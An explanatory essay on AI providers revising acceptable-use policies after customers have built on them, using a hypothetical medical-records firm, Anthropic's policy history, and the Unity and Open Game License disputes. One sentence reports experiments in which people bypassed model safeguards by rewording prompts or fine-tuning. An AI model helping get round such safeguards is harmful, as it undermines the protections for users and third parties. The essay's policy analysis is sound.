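# Changing the acceptable-use terms of AI models after people depend on them

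## What acceptable-use terms are and what changing them means

An acceptable-use policy, which some providers call a usage policy, lists the uses that an AI model's provider forbids or restricts. Typical entries are fraud, harassment, weapons design, and medical advice that no qualified person has checked. These lists can be long because a general-purpose model can produce almost any kind of content, and they differ a good deal between providers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 69 of them, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Eight of the 30 policies restricted medical advice.

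Developers write these lists alone and revise them often. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries since February 2021. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a yearly revision in response to new model capabilities and customers' feedback. Anthropic's latest revision took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's took effect eight days later. Each revision applies to firms that have already written software and signed customers in reliance on the old rules.

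Suppose a firm sells summaries of medical records. A clinic sends in a patient's file, sometimes hundreds of pages long. The firm's software passes it to an AI model, which returns one page with the diagnoses, the current medication and a suggested next step, such as lowering a dose because of a poor kidney result. The page goes into the patient's record before anyone at the firm or the clinic reads it. On May 1 the model's provider announces that from June 1 it will forbid medical use without a clinician's review. What the firm loses on June 1 depends on which of the provider's instruments has changed and on whose computers the model runs.

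### The layers of control

A licence is permission to copy and use something that belongs to somebody else, and it matters mainly when others receive the model itself. Terms of service are the contract under which a customer uses a service that the provider runs. The acceptable-use policy is a list that becomes binding, as Klyman explains, once the developer writes it into the terms of service or a copyright licence. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for its business customers, incorporate the usage policy by reference, so editing the policy changes the contract without anyone signing anything new. The change takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it or gives notice, or immediately if a change in the law prompted it.

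The policy also applies to people who never dealt with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers developers, customers who access Claude through a cloud company, and the end users of any product that uses Claude. In the example, terms like Anthropic's would cover the clinics and would allow the provider to suspend the firm for something a clinic did.

Technical safeguards work without anyone's agreement because they act directly on the model or the account. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run filters that block a request or an answer in real time. They can also warn an account holder, or slow, suspend or end the service to that account. These measures match the written policy only loosely. Klyman cites experiments in which people bypassed them by rewording a prompt or training the model further, and Anthropic points out that a block does not by itself mean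 the user broke a rule.

A company can also change the terms without changing the model. OpenAI's terms of use came to forbid tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, but the company said it had not changed how its model behaves, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. So the records firm's model may well answer on the morning of June 1 exactly as it did the night before.

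A model card describes a model and often names uses outside its intended scope, but it is not an enforceable contract. Private agreements can depart from the public list. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to particular partners. A small records firm is less likely to get such a deal than a government department.

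### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model runs on the servers of the provider or a partner, and customers reach it over a network. They never hold the thing itself. OpenAI grants its business customers a non-exclusive right to use its services for the term of the agreement, including the right to build them into products for others. When the agreement ends, no copy remains with the customer. Nor does the customer have much hold over the terms in the meantime. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative AI services, found that all the terms it examined may change at any time, with 30 days for the consumer to accept or leave. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that providers' contracts give customers a right to leave but no right to a stable model. (How far courts enforce such clauses is a matter of contract law.)

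An open-weight model is different because the provider publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that define how it behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access, and discontinue the model after release. The developer loses all these powers over downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that existing copies cannot be rolled back wholesale. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a model's output or its descendants, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges these signals harder to sustain once the weights are public.

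Use limits are also less common for open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Only 21.2% of the model cards referred to an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% of the models carried permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which make it legally difficult to impose one. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. When open developers do adopt a policy, it tends to be long, with an average of 24.5 restrictions in Klyman's count against 20 for closed developers. One explanation he offers is that developers lose little by adding a prohibition they cannot enforce.

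If the firm uses a hosted model under terms like Anthropic's, its software still runs on June 1, but every unreviewed page from then on breaches the contract. The provider may suspend access if it reasonably believes the firm or a clinic is breaking the policy, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. If a patient sues the provider over use that violated the policy, the firm must also defend the provider and pay any judgment. The pages from April and May are unaffected.

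How much the firm has to give up depends on how the terms are worded. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommendation on diagnosis or treatment before it reaches a patient as advice or anyone acts on it, but exempts internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation, so the firm could probably delete the suggested dose and keep the rest of the page. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, which also seems to apply more to the dose than to the summary. The invented ban is broader than either and would stop the whole product until the firm found a clinician.

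If the firm downloaded the weights in January and runs them itself, nothing on its servers changes on June 1. The provider has no account to suspend and no logs to read. The firm still has the licence that came with its copy, and whether the provider can change that licence depends on its wording. The firm might comply with the new terms anyway. Klyman expects companies to follow the policies of open-weight models out of legal caution, even where the developer cannot see what they do.

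The change hurts this firm later, when the provider releases a better model under the new terms. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep using and training the checkpoint it has (one saved version of the weights), but may be unable to progress further if it depends on someone else for new releases.

The firm can also rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, an arrangement that falls between the two. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum for this sort of reason. The cloud company can cut the firm off under its own policy, though Klyman found little evidence that such hosts had built tools to enforce the developers' policies. If cut off, the firm can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

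### Three meanings of "retroactive"

People who object to a change of terms often call it retroactive, which can mean any of three things. The table shows how each meaning applies to tightening, which forbids a use that the old terms allowed, and to loosening, which does the reverse.

| What the new rule touches | Tightening: the provider starts to require clinical review | Loosening: the provider drops a review rule it had before |
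|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | In June the provider suspends the firm for pages it made in April | The provider restores an account it had suspended for skipping review |
| Rights in copies already obtained | The provider declares that weights downloaded in January no longer carry permission for unreviewed medical use | The provider extends the wider permission to weights already on the firm's servers |
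| An existing user's future use | From June 1 the firm needs a clinician for every page | From June 1 the firm may let its reviewers go |

Anthropic promises in its commercial terms that changes "will not apply retroactively," which rules out punishing a customer under a new rule for past conduct. This protection is limited, because the same contract lets Anthropic end the agreement with any customer for convenience on 30 days' notice. It could therefore drop a customer over past conduct without changing the rules.

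Rights in existing copies can change only if the user has a copy. A hosted customer has only the model's output, not a copy of the model. Anthropic assigns that output to customers who comply with its terms. The records firm would keep its old summaries but could no longer make new ones in the same way.

New rules for an existing user's future use are, strictly speaking, prospective, but they feel retroactive because the user has already spent the money. Most revisions of a hosted model's policy are of this kind, and they cause the most confusion about the word "retroactive". A provider can truthfully deny that a change is retroactive even when it has wrecked a customer's investment.

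Whether a change tightens or loosens the terms can be just as contestable, and one revision often does both. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that the November 2026 policy dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns and took journalism off the high-risk list. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had put automatically published journalism on that list, alongside healthcare and insurance. Rijo's headline presents the rule on fake sites as a ban, but Anthropic maintains that its policy already prohibited networks of fabricated news sites, in clauses scattered over several sections, and describes most of the revision as clarification. Such a clarification still tightens the terms for a firm that had read the old clauses more generously.

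A developer can also describe a loosening of its terms as a clarification. Klyman notes that in January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI's changelog entry for that month mentions only clearer and more service-specific guidance.

### Who relies on the terms

Reliance means spending money or effort, or making other choices, because one expects the existing terms to last. The developer's reliance is the easiest to see. The records firm has tested its software against one model and promised clinics an automatic service at a price too low to cover a clinician's wages. Only some of what it has spent would still be useful if it switched to another provider.

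The firm's customers rely on the terms indirectly. A clinic may have stopped paying staff to write summaries, but it has no contract with the model's provider and may not know which model the firm uses. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to firms that build on the models, but does not require providers to enforce those policies. A provider's notice to the firm helps the clinic only if the firm passes it on.

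Patients haven't signed or spent anything, but the restriction exists for their sake. Anthropic describes its high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals". Tightening the terms helps patients if it works, and loosening them removes a check that patients probably never knew they had. Their interest also conflicts with the usual remedy for developers, grandfathering, which lets existing users keep the old terms and applies the new ones only to new users. If the provider grandfathers the records firm, patients at its clinics go without the review that patients of a newer competitor receive. A competitor that hired clinicians to comply with an old rule also has a grievance when the provider drops the rule, because its rivals no longer bear the cost.

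People hold four competing views on changing acceptable-use terms. Some think providers must be free to change terms as risks appear, while others think people who built on the old terms should keep them. A third group thinks the customer or the state should decide what a model may do. A fourth thinks use limits belong in law and private terms have little force. These groups disagree about whether new terms bind existing users, who should bear the burden of a change, who has the authority to set the limits, and whether the terms affect anyone's behaviour.

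## The view that providers must be free to change terms as risks appear

When a company releases a general-purpose model, it has not seen everything the model can do and has seen almost nothing of how people will use it, so a list of forbidden uses written at release will be wrong somewhere. Anthropic wrote "We expect to be surprised" in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* and predicted uses that developers had not anticipated. In its June 2024 usage policy, it promised updates as it learned about "unanticipated risks", and the current policy repeats the promise almost word for word.

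The argument is stronger for hosted models, because the provider keeps adding abilities after customers have signed up, and only the provider sees the traffic in which new kinds of misuse appear. If it had to honour its original terms for every existing customer, a fraudster who joined in January would keep the old permissions along with the honest firms. The provider would also have good reason to write very strict terms at the start and never relax them. On this view, customers get more freedom at first because the provider can restrict it later.

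Anthropic's record is a good test of this view because the company gives reasons for its revisions and keeps old versions online. Rijo counts five versions since September 2023. Anthropic gave about a month's notice of the two most recent, announcing one on August 15, 2025, to take effect on September 15, and the other on October 8, 2026, to take effect on November 12. Between those announcements, it also changed its rules on which companies may be customers.

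### What Anthropic changed and why

The table lists the main changes. The reasons come from Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) and *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), and from the October 2026 announcement. The verdicts in the third column are based on comparing the wording, and some differ from the company's description.

| Subject | Change | Direction | Reason Anthropic gave |
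|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (2025) | A new section on breaking into computers and networks | Mostly clarified | New agentic tools, and misuse in its March 2025 threat report |
| Political content (2025) | A ban on all campaigning and lobbying shrank to deception, disruption and voter targeting | Loosened | Users said the ban blocked policy research and civic education |
| High-risk advice (2025) | Human review and disclosure applied only to consumer-facing output | Loosened | More use by businesses |
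| Police use (2025) | Simpler wording replaced a list of exceptions | Disputable | The exceptions were hard to follow |
| Ownership (2025) | No service to firms majority-owned from unsupported regions | Tightened | National security, and rivals copying its models |
| Influence operations (2026) | One section gathered scattered rules on fake accounts and sites | Mostly clarified | State media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude this way |
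| Weapons (2026) | The ban now names targeting and fire-control software and the arming of drones | Clarified, perhaps tightened | Misuse seen in the past year |
| Surveillance (2026) | The ban now names stored data, and the policy lists permitted analysis | Both | Misuse seen in the past year |
| Physical actions (2026) | Hardware that could injure people needs a human able to stop it | Tightened | Claude's longer and more independent work |
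| Political targeting (2026) | The ban on personalised targeting went | Loosened | Continuing refinement of the political rules |
| Abuse of models (2026) | No "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Claude | Tightened | To address abusive behaviour toward its models |

The rule on physical actions fits the argument best. It applies when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for example by steering a vehicle, running a press or adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature. The June 2024 policy had no such rule, and a company selling a chatbot then had little reason to write one. A robotics firm that let the model set its own limits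 may now face an expensive controller redesign in five weeks, but few people would want the firm to keep the old terms.

The same argument applies to loosening terms, as Anthropic's rules on political content show. In 2024 Anthropic banned campaigning and lobbying outright, and its *Elections readiness* (2024) explained that nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, a party or an issue. The company later said it had chosen the blanket ban because the risks to elections were unknown. Users complained that the ban ruled out legitimate work, and Anthropic relaxed it twice. A provider that could not revise its terms would have had to either keep a crude ban for years or go without one in a year of major elections.

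Some evidence suggests that the worst fears about elections did not come true on Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and roughly one conversation in 50,000 contained a request that broke the election rules. These figures provide weaker support for ending the targeting ban than they appear to, because a consultancy that writes thousands of personalised messages to voters would probably build its own software on Claude rather than use the app. Anthropic also published the figures six days after it had announced the change.

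### Misuse that was already forbidden

Three of the 2026 changes, on influence operations, weapons and surveillance, were based on misuse that Anthropic had caught. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company disrupted operations by suspected state-backed groups, spyware vendors, criminals and others, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases of spying and weapons software with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. In one of them, an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces, according to *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026).

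These cases are serious, and they are what we would expect to see if the argument is right, but they do not show that Anthropic needed new terms. It stopped every one of these operations before the November policy took effect. By Anthropic's own account, noted earlier, the old rules already covered the fake news sites. The June 2024 policy had banned battlefield management, the tracking of people's location or communications without consent, and the design of systems meant to kill. In these cases the company needed the power to watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its filters, and it could have that power under fixed terms.

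New wording matters more to customers who intend to obey it. A state propaganda office does not consult the usage policy, but a marketing agency's lawyers do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, makes the point that a customer or a firm's own legal department can now hold an explicit rule against the firm, even if Anthropic calls the rule a clarification. One of the guide's examples is a feature that analyses employees' messages person by person. Its maker now needs a clear basis in consent or law that will satisfy the model provider as well as the works council and European data-protection law. So the people whose misuse justifies a revision are often not the people who bear its cost. (Whether such revisions reduce misuse at all is a separate matter.)

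A change described as "clarification" can also alter what customers must do. Under the June 2024 policy, a qualified professional had to review medical recommendations that directly affected individuals, which would seem to include the doses the medical-records firm suggests. In 2025 Anthropic said it was "clarifying" that the requirement covered consumer-facing output and not dealings between businesses. The firm sells only to clinics, so it could reasonably have concluded that it no longer needed a reviewer and dismissed its clinician that autumn. The 2026 policy, which Anthropic also presented as clarification, lists adjusting a dose as a high-risk recommendation and has no general exemption for sales to businesses. The firm would therefore have had to hire another clinician the following autumn.

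The police rules raise a similar doubt. The June 2024 policy banned every official law-enforcement application except back-office work and certain analysis, such as searches for missing persons. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had simplified the wording without changing what it allowed. Yet the current policy bans only a list of police uses and any others that impair people's liberty or rights, so unlisted uses that were once forbidden by default are now allowed by default. Anthropic also loosened its rule on scoring people for trustworthiness, which it banned outright in 2024 and now bans only where the people scored have neither been told nor agreed.

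### When the reason is not about use

The ownership rule of September 2025 stretches the argument further. Anthropic already refused to serve certain regions, including China, but found that companies from those regions were gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. It therefore barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. The rule did respond to a newly discovered loophole, but it applies regardless of how a customer uses Claude. A Chinese-owned logistics firm in Singapore that had always followed the usage policy would lose access just as a military contractor would. Such a firm would also have had no time to prepare, because the rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

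Anthropic's security concern was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate. Its competitive concern was that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on the output of another) and then "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies, a group that includes Anthropic.

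Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) put the expected loss of revenue from the rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a large sum for the company at the time. This is decent evidence that Anthropic believed its security argument. But a firm may also give up sales to hold back a competitor, and both aims would lead to the same rule, so an outsider cannot tell how much each one mattered.

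The usage policy also mixes these purposes. Its universal prohibitions cover nerve agents and child abuse, but also training a model on Claude's output without permission and reselling access through consumer subscriptions. The ban on reselling protects Anthropic's prices at least as much as it protects the public. The September 2026 threat report lists illicit distillation as one of seven "harm areas", alongside biological misuse and fraud. Distillation may well be dangerous if it strips out a model's safeguards, but it would hurt Anthropic's business even if it were safe.

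The rule against cruelty to models departs from the argument in another way, since it protects the model rather than a person. Its practical effect is probably small. Anthropic said the rule would apply only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026), and Cornelißen considers it the least important change for product teams. Still, providers defend the power to change terms as a response to emerging risks, and Anthropic also used it to write a contested ethical view into its customers' contracts.

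### Loosening for military users

Other companies have used the same freedom to open their models to defence work. When OpenAI dropped its "military and warfare" wording in January 2024, it kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. The company said that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its October 2025 policy, OpenAI still banned weapons development and allowed national-security and intelligence uses only with its review and approval.

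Meta instead kept its ban on military uses of Llama, its family of open-weight models, but made exceptions. In November 2024 it opened the models to US national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The general ban remained in the acceptable-use policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, so a defence start-up without Meta's permission was still bound by a rule from which Lockheed Martin was exempt.

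Google changed a promise about its own conduct, not its terms for customers. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Its new principles are much vaguer, promising human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

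Like Anthropic when it relaxed its political rules, OpenAI said that a broad phrase had ruled out work it considered harmless. Meta and Google mostly appealed to competition between states, and neither claimed to have learned that military use was safer than it had thought. A defender of providers' freedom can rightly reply that a changed world is also a good reason to change the rules. But once the argument covers any change in a provider's circumstances or opinions, it no longer depends on risks found after release and would justify almost any revision.

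### Who judges the reasons

No outside body decides whether a new risk is real, whether a new rule addresses it, or whether a change is fairly called a "clarification". Even the tailored limits for government customers depend on whether the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The latest revision also gives the company more room to enforce its rules. Rijo points out that it can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 policy let it act when it learned of one.

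Acting on suspicion can be sensible, because a provider that waits for proof of a cyberattack may act too late. The new policy softens the change by adding warnings and limits as possible responses, so a suspected customer need not lose its account at once. Security and life-science researchers can also apply for adjusted safeguards. But Anthropic still writes the rule, decides whether a customer has probably broken it, and chooses the penalty.

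Publishing reasons is only a partial check, because it does not give anyone the power to reverse a bad decision. Anthropic archives its old policies and describes the misuse it finds, so readers can see that the old rules already covered much of that misuse and that some clarifications changed what was allowed. OpenAI's changelog entry for January 2024 gave readers much less information. A provider that names the risk it has found and changes only the clause that deals with it has a much better claim to bind existing customers than one that cites its evolving approach.

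### Objecting and leaving

Defenders of providers' freedom answer that customers and staff supply the missing check, because a company that abuses its power will hear complaints and eventually lose business or employees. Complaints do have some effect. Anthropic credits users with persuading it that the political ban was too broad. It also emails customers when it changes the usage policy, so they at least have a chance to object.

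However, customers who complain this way are mostly asking for permission to do more, and the provider earns more when it agrees. The voters who receive targeted messages and the patients whose records go unreviewed are not customers, so they have no contact at the provider to complain to. Mainly governments can realistically negotiate a particular clause, and even they may fail, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War showed.

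Threatening to leave is a weak threat too. The Chinese-owned firms could not use it in 2025 because Anthropic was expelling them. For other customers, it works only if a competitor offers better terms. OpenAI, Meta and Google all moved toward defence work within 13 months, so a customer who objected to that move by one of them would have found the other two making the same move.

Staff have sometimes had more success in changing a company's limits. The clearest case is Google, which wrote its weapons pledge in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google also let that contract lapse. But the company remained free to revise its own rules, and it withdrew the pledge less than seven years later.

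## The view that people who built on the old terms should keep them

A company that can withdraw a pledge about its own conduct can withdraw a permission just as easily. People who hold the second view think it should not withdraw a permission from customers who have already built on it. A provider wins customers partly by offering attractive terms. Once those customers have spent money they cannot get back, the provider can worsen the terms without losing them, a problem economists call hold-up.

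Suppose the medical-records firm spent $300,000 fitting and testing its software around one model, and would waste $200,000 of that by switching to an equally good rival. Before spending anything, the firm would have chosen the rival if the provider had demanded an extra $50,000. Once it has spent the money, the provider can impose any new cost below $200,000 and the firm will still lose less by staying. Firms that expect this will build less or insist on a guarantee, so a believable promise of stable terms also benefits the provider.

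A change to an acceptable-use policy can have the same effect as a price rise. A provider might forbid customers from using its model to summarize medical records automatically, then sell such summaries in its own healthcare product. If the ban also covered the provider's own products, it would hurt a firm that had built on the model to summarize records just as much, but it would not be hold-up because the provider would earn nothing from it. The firm would still have lost money by relying on the old terms, and supporters of the view need to explain why that loss deserves protection.

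### What reliance entitles people to

Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, separated three interests that a court may protect when someone breaks a promise. The restitution interest is the value that the promise-breaker received and should give back. For the records firm, this might be fees it paid in advance for a service it can no longer use. The reliance interest is what the other person lost by acting on the promise, and protecting it means putting that person back where they were before the promise. The firm's losses might include the cost of its testing and any rival offer it turned down. The expectation interest is what the person would have had if the promise had been kept, which for the firm might be the profit it hoped to make from selling summaries.

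Fuller and Perdue thought the case for a remedy was stronger when the person who caused a loss also gained from it. Following Aristotle, they reasoned that if A takes one unit from B, the gap between them grows by two units, but if B's loss enriches nobody, it grows by only one. On this reasoning, a user has a stronger grievance against a provider that exploits the user's dependence to extract better terms for itself, known as hold-up, than against one that adopts an honest safety rule causing the same loss.

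The ranking weakens the case for keeping the old terms permanently, because doing so would protect the expectation interest, the weakest of the three. Reliance by itself would justify only repaying the wasted costs, or leaving the old terms in place long enough for the firm to recover them. Fuller and Perdue did defend full enforcement on practical grounds, since losses such as a rejected offer are hard to prove. A later article, *Against Fuller and Perdue*, argues that modern theories of contract make little use of the three interests and that the interests describe court decisions poorly. The three interests still help sort out what a user has lost, but they will not settle a dispute.

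US courts sometimes protect people who relied on a promise, even without an ordinary contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Someone must have made a promise that they should have expected another person to act on, the other person must have acted on it, and enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court can award less than the promise's full value. The difficulty for AI customers is showing that there was a promise, because permitting a use today is not obviously a promise to permit it next year.

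### Unity's fee on finished games

Unity, which sells a game engine, made such a promise. The engine consists of an Editor for building games and a Runtime, the code that ships in every copy of a game and makes it playable. In January 2019, after a row over terms that restricted outside services, Ante (2019) announced in *Updated Terms of Service and commitment to being an open platform* that developers who stayed on one version of Unity could also stay on that version's terms. Ante added that this was practical only if the old version still received bug fixes, so the promise covered versions with long-term support. Unity wrote the promise into its Editor terms and began posting changes on GitHub, a public code-hosting site.

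Unity later removed the clause. *Unity followup* (2023) found a similar paragraph in the October 2022 terms but none in those of April 2023. According to a developer on Unity's forum, the company also took down the GitHub record sometime after July 2022.

In an unusually clear example of hold-up, Unity (2023) announced on September 12 that from January it would charge a fee each time someone installed a successful game. On the free Personal plan, the standard fee was 20 cents per install, and it applied once a game had earned $200,000 in the past 12 months and reached 200,000 lifetime installs. A free mobile game that earned ten cents per player and gained three million players a year would therefore take in $300,000 and owe up to $600,000. The developer could avoid this by paying for the Pro plan, where the fee started at $1 million in revenue. The law firm Taylor Wessing thought the change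 seemed designed to push customers toward more expensive plans. Unity also offered credits against the fee to developers who adopted its other services.

Games that had been on sale for years would owe the fee on new installs. Unity nevertheless told developers on its forum that the fee was not retroactive, because it would apply only to installs after January 1, although earlier installs would count toward the threshold. This was narrowly true, but it did not help developers with finished games, who could not go back and build them on another engine. One customer of about 12 years said they were "almost stuck" with Unity after learning its tools and buying thousands of pounds' worth of assets. They expected the fee to make little difference to their own projects and objected mainly that nothing prevented another increase. Unity's assurance that the fee would spare more than 90% of customers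 did not address that objection.

A developer writing as runevision argued in *Unity versions not affected by Unity Runtime Fee* that the old clause still legally protected anyone who stayed on the 2022 version or an earlier one. A Unity employee passed on a lawyer's reply that "the only version of our terms is the most current version". Taylor Wessing mostly sided with Unity, because the promise was in the Editor terms and Unity's general terms overrode those. Under the general terms, anyone who disagreed could only stop using the product. The firm saw a breach of trust more than a breach of law, though it thought promissory estoppel under California law might limit Unity if developers had relied heavily on the old terms. Developers would have had decent evidence of a promise in Ante's post and in a statement that a commenter on runevision's page said Unity's chief executive made to developers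 in 2019, "We will not make TOS changes retroactive."

The developers never had to test this in court. In *An open letter to our community*, published on September 22, Whitten (2023) apologised, exempted existing games and current projects from the fee unless developers upgraded them to the next version, and restored the right to stay on a version's terms. Unity added this right to its Editor terms again in November 2023, with an exception for changes that the law requires. A year later Bromberg (2024), the new chief executive, announced in *A message to our community* that Unity was cancelling the fee for games altogether.

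### The Open Game License

Wizards of the Coast publishes the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Since 2000 its Open Game License (OGL) has let other publishers copy and adapt the text of the game's rules without paying. Many small companies built product lines on it. Wizards of the Coast's *FAQ* (2004) said that if the company changed the licence in a way that publishers disliked, "you could continue to use an earlier, acceptable version at your option".

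A draft replacement that leaked in January 2023 declared the existing version, 1.0a, no longer authorised. It also required creators to register new products and demanded royalties from companies earning more than $750,000 a year, according to The Conversation.

Version 1.0a granted a "perpetual" licence but did not contain the word "irrevocable". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2023), a US digital-rights group, explained that a perpetual licence does not expire, but its owner may still be able to withdraw it. An irrevocable one stays in force as long as the user keeps to its conditions. Wizards evidently knew the difference, because in its leaked draft it claimed an "irrevocable" right to use what other creators published, as Schaub, writing for the law firm Katten, pointed out.

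EFF at first thought that Wizards could probably revoke the licence. It changed its mind after seeing early statements in which Wizards treated the licence as a contract with obligations on both sides. Under the law of Washington, Wizards' home state, one party cannot withdraw an offer that the other has already accepted. On that reading, publishers who had used the licence could keep its benefits, but Wizards could close it to newcomers.

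Wizards based its own case on the word "authorized". The licence allowed people to use "any authorized version", and a FAQ the company had prepared, quoted by the gaming blog DMDavid, took this to mean that Wizards could decide which versions remained authorised. EFF thought the phrase more naturally covered any version Wizards had ever authorised, and noted that courts read ambiguous terms of this kind against whoever drafted them. Ryan Dancey, one of the licence's architects, said in EN World's *Ryan Dancey -- Hasbro Cannot Deauthorize OGL* that the company would have listed such a power if it had wanted one. Wizards' separate licence for its D20 System trademarks gives his argument some support. That licence was revocable, and Wizards revoked it en masse in 2008, according to *Open Gaming* (2021).

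Wizards backed down in stages. In mid-January, it dropped the royalties and the claim on creators' work in *An Update on the Open Game License (OGL)*, published on D&D Beyond, its website for players. A new draft on January 19 included the word "irrevocable" and left alone products already published under the old licence, 1.0a, but still withdrew that licence for new work. According to D&D Beyond's *Starting the OGL 'Playtest'*, this was because Wizards could not act against harmful or discriminatory content if its publisher could choose the old licence.

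More than 15,000 people answered a survey about this draft, and 89% were dissatisfied with the plan to withdraw 1.0a, even though Wizards had already dropped the royalties. On January 27, Brink announced in *OGL 1.0a & Creative Commons* that the old licence would stay unchanged. Wizards also released the core rules under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that the company does not control and cannot revoke. Wizards gave up its rule on hateful content as well, and asked players to help keep the game welcoming.

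### Users who were warned

Defenders of providers' freedom reply that nobody forced these people to sign. Unity's general terms of early 2026 let the company change its fees with notice and treat continued use as acceptance. Anthropic's commercial terms give it a similar power to change its usage policy. A customer who accepts such a clause can allow for the risk in its prices, negotiate better terms or split its work between providers. A customer who does none of these is partly responsible for its loss.

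This is a good objection, and it is stronger for hosted AI models than for the game companies Unity and Wizards. Both companies had specifically assured people that they could keep earlier terms, while contracts for hosted models mostly promise a right to leave.

But a modification clause gives customers notice only that the terms may change, with little indication of why. When Anthropic promises updates in response to unanticipated risks, a customer has reason to expect new rules on cyberattacks, but much less reason to expect a rule that drives business to one of Anthropic's own products. The notice also doesn't make it any easier to leave once the customer has built its product. And Unity's customers had read a specific promise alongside the general warning, so it seems harsh to call them careless for believing the promise.

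### Permission to harm other people

The hold-up argument concerns only the provider and the firm that built on its model, but safety rules protect other people. If unreviewed summaries lead doctors to give patients the wrong dose, the firm's investment gives it no right to keep producing them. The provider could not have sold the firm that right, because the patients never agreed to bear the risk.

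Supporters of the reliance view can agree that a danger to patients is a reason to stop the summaries without accepting that the firm should bear the whole cost, especially if the provider had advertised the model for medical work. The provider could refund part of what the firm had spent, or pay for a clinician while the firm redesigned its product.

The objection also holds only if the new rule prevents harm. Wizards' argument about hateful content was sound, since a new restriction achieves little if everyone can choose the old licence. The same is true of any AI safety rule that exempts existing users. However, the company named no hateful product that had used the licence in any of its three January statements, and its first draft had combined the restriction with royalties, so publishers had good reason to doubt that content was the main concern. Anthropic has better support for its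 rules on weapons and surveillance because it has published cases of misuse.

One compromise, used in Unity's November 2023 terms, is to let users keep the old terms unless the law requires a change. That would protect the records firm from a provider's whim, but it would also prevent the provider from acting against a new danger until a legislature or regulator did, which could take years.

### Whether fixed terms backfire

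A provider that can never withdraw a permission may grant fewer permissions. It might, for instance, ban all medical use at release when it would otherwise have allowed it and watched for problems. This is plausible, but the evidence from these two companies is thin and mixed. Wizards published the fourth edition of Dungeons & Dragons under a new licence with its own conditions instead of the OGL, but returned to the OGL for the fifth edition. Wizards of the Coast's *Dungeons & Dragons 4th Edition Game System License FAQ* (2009) describes the new licence. PocketGamer.biz reported that Unity raised its subscription prices for larger customers when it cancelled the fee, and renewed its promise on old terms at the same time. Developers may therefore have paid for the promise through higher subscription prices, though they could see the price before they renewed.

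A promise can also be narrow enough to leave the provider considerable freedom. Unity tied its promise to a version, so new terms could still apply to anyone who upgraded. *HashiCorp's New Licensing* describes how HashiCorp, which makes infrastructure software, left its earlier releases under their old licence when it changed its terms. The article also discusses PolyForm Shield, a standard licence that forbids using software to compete with its maker. If the maker later launches a product that competes with an existing user's, the user may keep using the versions that were already available. This clause addresses hold-up directly and places few other limits on the maker.

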